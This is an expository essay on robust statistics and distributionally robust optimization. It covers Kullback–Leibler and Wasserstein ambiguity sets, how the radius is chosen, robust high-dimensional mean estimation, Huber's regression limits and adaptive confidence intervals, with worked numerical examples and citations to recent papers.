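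Most early work followed Scarf in fixing the mean and variance, or some other moments. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye let the mean and covariance matrix vary within limits estimated from data, and showed that standard software can often solve the resulting problems. But very different distributions can have the same moments. Even a retailer with unlimited records, who knows the mean and variance of demand exactly, still has to guard against the two-point distribution that determined Scarf's order, because it has the same mean and variance and so stays in the set.

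To avoid this, later authors put a ball around a reference distribution P, usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of n past observations probability 1/n. One choice is all distributions Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is at most a radius ρ. Searching such a ball sounds hard, but it reduces to choosing one number. For any λ > 0, the formula behind Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion, with losses in place of utilities, gives

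E_Q(L) − λ KL(Q‖P) ≤ λ log E_P(e^(L/λ)).

Inside the ball λ KL(Q‖P) is at most λρ, so E_Q(L) cannot exceed λρ + λ log E_P(e^(L/λ)). The bound is exact for the Q that reweights P in proportion to e^(L/λ), if λ makes the divergence of that Q equal to ρ. Therefore, unless the radius is so large that no such λ exists,

sup over Q of E_Q(L) = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P(e^(L/λ)) }.

For a small radius the best λ is large. If L has mean μ and variance σ² under P, the logarithmic term is then close to μ + σ²/(2λ). Minimizing λρ + σ²/(2λ) gives λ = σ/√(2ρ), and the worst expectation is approximately

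μ + √(2ρσ²).

With a mean loss of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and ρ = 0.02, this is 1 + √0.16 = 1.4. It is exact if the losses are normal.

Suppose instead that the five losses on record are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, which also have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The worst distribution in the ball raises the probability of the large loss from 0.20 to about 0.284, so the worst expectation is 1.42. A rival decision with a mean loss of 1.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.5 has a worst expectation of about 1.3. A decision maker who minimizes the worst expectation would therefore switch to it, despite its higher mean loss.

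The approximation penalizes variance, including variance from unusually good outcomes, so a decision can be rejected because it occasionally does very well. However, as Blanchet and colleagues note, adding a variance penalty directly can turn an easy convex problem into a hard non-convex one, while minimizing the worst-case expectation over the ball keeps it convex.

### Moving observations instead of reweighting them

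The distributions in a divergence ball around past data only reweight outcomes that have already occurred, so if the records contain no flood, they all give floods zero probability. A set based on Wasserstein distance can include new outcomes. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Changing the 320 in the gauge data to 220 moves one fifth of the probability by 100 nm, an average of 20 nm. Moving all five readings by 20 nm gives the same average.

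In regression, such a set leads to a familiar method. Suppose a line predicts y by bx, with errors eᵢ = yᵢ − bxᵢ. Nature may move each xᵢ by an amount Δᵢ, provided that the average of Δᵢ² is at most δ. The errors become eᵢ − bΔᵢ. Writing RMS for the root of the average squared error, the triangle inequality gives a new RMS of at most

RMS(e) + |b|√δ.

Nature attains this limit by moving each observation in proportion to its existing error. The statistician therefore minimizes the RMS error plus a penalty of √δ times the absolute slope. With δ = 0.01, a slope of 3 and an RMS error of 2 give 2.3, while a slope of 1 and an RMS error of 2.1 give 2.2, so the statistician chooses the flatter line although it fits the past data slightly worse. With many predictors and a suitable measure of distance, the penalty becomes √δ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This is the square-root LASSO,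 which statisticians already used because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

This gives such penalties a clear meaning, but it does not make the method resistant to outliers. If the technician estimates the gauge's length under squared error and Nature can move the readings in the same way, the worst RMS error of an estimate T is RMS(x − T) + √δ. The extra term does not depend on T, so the best estimate is still the mean, 235, whatever the radius. The mean is distributionally robust in this sense, but a single misread value can still move it arbitrarily far.

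### Choosing the radius

If the ball contains the distribution that applies when the decision takes effect, the decision's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case expectation that the optimizer calculated. Researchers therefore often try to choose a ball that contains the true distribution with high probability. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) sets a Wasserstein radius using theorems about how far a sample's empirical distribution is likely to be from the true one, so that the worst-case loss bounds the true risk with probability at least 1 − β. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for the running cost of a controlled system, but notes that its radius may be too conservative in practice.

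The conservatism comes partly from dimension. With d > 2 variables, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it came from typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d). With ten variables, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

A good guarantee does not require the ball to contain the truth. Blanchet and colleagues describe a weaker condition, that the ball should contain at least one distribution with the same best decision as the true one. For a Kullback–Leibler ball and a single unknown quantity, a large-sample theorem then gives the radius

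ρ = 3.84/(2n)

for 95 percent confidence, where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. With 96 observations this is 0.02, the radius in the example. Substituting it into the small-radius formula gives

μ + 1.96σ/√n,

the upper end of the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the mean loss. A statistician who would have calculated that limit anyway gets no new protection from the ball when judging one fixed decision. The gain comes from using the limit to choose among decisions.

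Recent work tries to keep the worst-case guarantee while being less conservative. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026), an ambiguity set with a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to bound the loss on new data. The expected loss of the chosen decision then approaches the best possible at the same rate, so robustness does not slow convergence. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses separate calibration data to find a radius that shrinks to zero as those data accumulate.

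These methods deal with sampling error. If conditions may also change, the size of the change can't be estimated from past data, and the radius has to stay positive however large the sample is. Blanchet and colleagues accept that choosing the radius is then not purely a statistical problem. Sometimes the purpose suggests a limit. A lender, for example, might want to protect small groups of borrowers from a rule that suits only the majority. If no observation may receive more than ten times its original weight, the set covers every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

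Even when the distribution does not change, the usual shrinking radius gives the estimate a bias of order 1/√n, as large as its random error. In smooth problems, its mean squared error is therefore larger than that of the estimate that minimizes the average loss. Blanchet and colleagues call this a valid criticism, but defend the method for problems where data are scarce relative to the number of unknowns, or where the goal is to limit a risk other than mean squared error.

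### A mean with thousands of coordinates

Robust statistics had its own difficulty with large problems. Suppose each observation is a list of p measurements, normal with variance 1 around an unknown centre and independent of each other, and a fraction ε of the observations is bad. The error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from the true centre. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is of order

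√(p/n) + ε.

The ε term does not grow with p. But taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error of order ε√p, because bad observations all placed far out in one corner shift every median at once. With p = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, ε√p is 1, compared with 0.01 for ε alone. More exactly, each median shifts by 0.0127, which puts the estimate 1.27 from the centre. The separate sampling error, √(p/n), is much smaller than this with a million observations, at 0.1, and falls to 0.01 only with 100 million.

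In 1975 Tukey proposed a median that takes every direction into account. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the observations on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In the example, with a large sample, at least 49.5 percent of the observations lie on each side of any boundary through the true centre. Only about 11 percent lie beyond the boundary that passes through the point given by the separate medians, at right angles to the line joining that point to the true centre, so that point is not the Tukey median. In 2018 Mengjie Chen, Chao Gao and Zhao Ren proved that the Tukey median's error is of the best possible order. However, no known method computes it quickly in many dimensions, and the general problem is NP-hard.

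Discarding distant observations does not solve the problem either. With 10,000 coordinates, nearly all the good observations lie between 98 and 102 from the centre, so distance does not distinguish them from bad observations 100 away. But if 1 percent of the observations are bad and lie 100 away in a single direction, they shift the mean by 1.

In 2016 two groups of computer scientists found fast methods that work. Ilias Diakonikolas and five colleagues used the fact that bad observations cannot shift the mean much without also increasing the variance. A fraction ε of bad observations at distance D shifts the mean by εD and adds about εD² to the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance rises from 1 to about 100. Their algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes observations that are extreme in that direction, and repeats. Once no direction has a variance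 above, say, 1.05, the remaining bad observations, if they make up 1 percent of the data, can shift the mean by only about √(0.01 × 0.05), or 0.02.

Another version keeps all the observations but gives them weights of at most 1/((1 − ε)n), chosen so that the variance is close to 1 in every direction. With n = 5 and ε = 0.2, this limit is the 1/4 from the gauge example. Kevin Lai and two colleagues found a method that needs weaker assumptions and whose error grows slowly with the number of coordinates. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who design radar and mobile networks, still dates efficient high-dimensional methods from about 2016.

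The problem is now essentially solved for the normal mean. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that fast algorithms achieve an error of order √(p/n) + ε without knowing ε. Researchers have found evidence that fast algorithms cannot match the best possible accuracy for some related problems, including regression and covariance estimation, or for the mean itself if Nature can also remove good observations.

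Dependent data are harder to handle. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) studies a system whose state at each moment is a fixed linear function of the previous state plus noise. The system is observed in a single run, and a fraction ε of the recorded states is corrupt. The paper's error bound contains a term of order √(dε), where d is the number of state variables. With four variables and 1 percent corruption, this term is 0.2 before constants and logarithmic factors, and longer observation does not reduce it. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi think this is probably close to the best possible when the goal is to recover the corruptions as well as learn the system, but not when the goal is only to learn the system. Their combinatorial method assumes that the number of corrupt states is known.

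### As many coefficients as the data allow

The number of coefficients also matters in regression, a problem Huber raised in his 1972 Wald Lectures. Donoho and Montanari derived a guaranteed variance of 1/(I(F₀) − 1/m) for his estimator with m observations per coefficient. Without contamination, I(F₀) is 1 and this equals m/(m − 1), the variance of ordinary least squares with normal predictors.

The loss of 1/m arises because the coefficients are estimated together. An error in one coefficient adds to the apparent noise for all the others, which increases their errors. This feedback converges if there is enough information about each coefficient. Otherwise the bound on the variance becomes infinite.

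The critical number of observations per coefficient is 1/I(F₀), which is also Huber's minimax variance for a single location parameter. At 10 percent contamination, it is 1.49. With two observations per coefficient, the guaranteed variance rises from 5.84 at 10 percent contamination to 13.9 at 15 percent and 136.4 at 18.75 percent, and becomes infinite at 19.24 percent. With five observations per coefficient, the variance doesn't become infinite until contamination reaches about 46 percent.

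Huber once considered it an advantage of his estimator that its variance never broke down in this way, unlike the variance of estimators whose ψ returns to zero. His claim is correct for a single location. The new result applies only to Huber's family of ψ functions, so it does not show that every method fails at the same ratio.

### When nobody knows the share of bad readings

The median does not require a value for ε, but a confidence interval has to state how far off the estimate might be, and that depends on ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, start from a 95 percent interval around the median of normal readings with variance 1, which extends

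2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

on either side. For 10,000 readings and ε = 0.01 this is 0.061. A statistician who knows only that ε is at most 0.05 could always use 0.05, but the interval would then never shrink below 0.128 on either side, however clean the data are.

Luo and Gao asked whether an interval can adapt to the actual contamination. They proved that it can, but that its length is at best of order

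1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

instead of 1/√n + ε. Halving 1/√n takes four times as many readings. Halving 1/√(log n) means raising the number of readings to the fourth power, from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. This is true even if every reading is good, as long as the interval has to remain valid in case some are not.

The reason is that bad readings can disguise a shift. Compare clean readings centred at 0 with a mixture in which 95 percent of the readings have centre r and Nature chooses the rest. Nature can add readings wherever the shifted curve is too low, but it cannot remove them where 0.95φ(x − r) exceeds φ(x). For small r, this excess occurs only beyond about 0.051/r. For r = 0.013, that is almost four standard deviations from the centre, and the excess there is too small to detect in a million readings.

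The next table gives a value of r for which no test could correctly distinguish clean data from the mixture more than about 56 percent of the time when the two are equally likely.

| Readings | Half-width of the usual interval for clean data | Shift that 5 percent of bad readings can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 0.0020 | 0.013 |
| 100 million | 0.00020 | 0.010 |

An interval that is valid in both cases must usually include the hidden shift, even when the data are clean. This hardly matters with 10,000 readings, but with 100 million it makes the interval about fifty times as wide as the usual one.

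Luo and Gao's interval has the right order of length, but it is not practical. With 10,000 clean readings it extends about 0.62 on either side, whereas an interval around the median that assumes 5 percent contamination extends only about 0.09. The median-based interval remains shorter at any realistic sample size. For now, a laboratory that can defend an upper limit on ε should use that limit.

In many dimensions the difficulty is also computational. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the best diameter of a confidence region for p coordinates is of order 1/√(log(n/p)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). They also studied algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as many standard methods do. To produce a region of diameter 1/√m, these algorithms need either exponentially many averages or a precision that takes about p^m observations, up to a constant in the exponent. They give an algorithm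 with matching performance, which searches for weights on the observations that make the averages of their powers and products, up to degree m, match those of a normal distribution. Stating the uncertainty is therefore harder than estimating the mean, which can be done quickly and without knowing ε.

The result depends on the model. Luo and Gao found that adaptive intervals are shorter for distributions with lighter tails than the normal. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) identifies a regression setting in which adapting to an unknown ε is possible.

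### Readings that all move a little

Huber's contamination model leaves most readings unchanged but lets a few move any distance. An instrument that rounds its output or drifts with temperature instead shifts every reading slightly. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023), by Chao and Dobriban, studies estimation when the data have moved by at most ε in Wasserstein distance and the target is still the original distribution.

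The mean is hard to improve on for estimating a location. If readings move by ε on average, their mean moves by at most ε. No estimator has a smaller worst-case bias, because moving every reading by ε in the same direction produces data that look exactly like clean data with a different centre.

Estimating the height of a density curve at a point is more complicated. The usual method, kernel smoothing, counts the readings within a distance h, called the bandwidth, and gives less weight to those farther away. A wide bandwidth blurs the curve and causes a bias of order h^s, where s measures the curve's smoothness. A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate sensitive to small movements of the readings. Each reading's contribution changes at a rate of up to 1/h², so a movement of ε seems to cause an error of order ε/h².

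This is too pessimistic, because only a share of about h of the readings is close enough to matter. If ε limits the root of the average squared movement, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ε × √(h × 1/h⁴), or ε/h^(3/2). Setting this equal to the bias h^s gives the best bandwidth for heavy contamination, ε^(1/(s + 3/2)). The minimax squared error is then of order

max{ n^(−2s/(2s+1)), ε^(2s/(s+3/2)) }.

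*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (Dobriban, 2025) describes how this result came about. For s = 2, Chao and Dobriban had known only that the contamination term was between ε^1.6 and ε. Working with the language model GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, Dobriban proved that it is ε^1.14. The model suggested the sharper error bound and a technique for the matching lower bound, but it also gave some incorrect references and skipped details that took days to fill in.

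With s = 2 and 10,000 readings, movements smaller than about 0.0016 do not change the order of the error. At ε = 0.01, contamination dominates the error and the bandwidth should be about 0.27 instead of 0.16, ignoring constants, but the method is still ordinary smoothing. Dobriban notes that smoothing and averaging can, by contrast, be very sensitive to Huber's contamination, and that statisticians then need methods more like the median.

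A laboratory's data may contain both kinds of error, rounding in every reading and an occasional misread digit. For a location with known scale, Huber's estimator limits the effect of both. Raising every reading by η raises the estimate by η, and raising the readings by smaller amounts cannot raise it more, because ψ never decreases. Rounding the gauge readings to the nearest 5 nm therefore changes the estimate by at most 2.5 nm.
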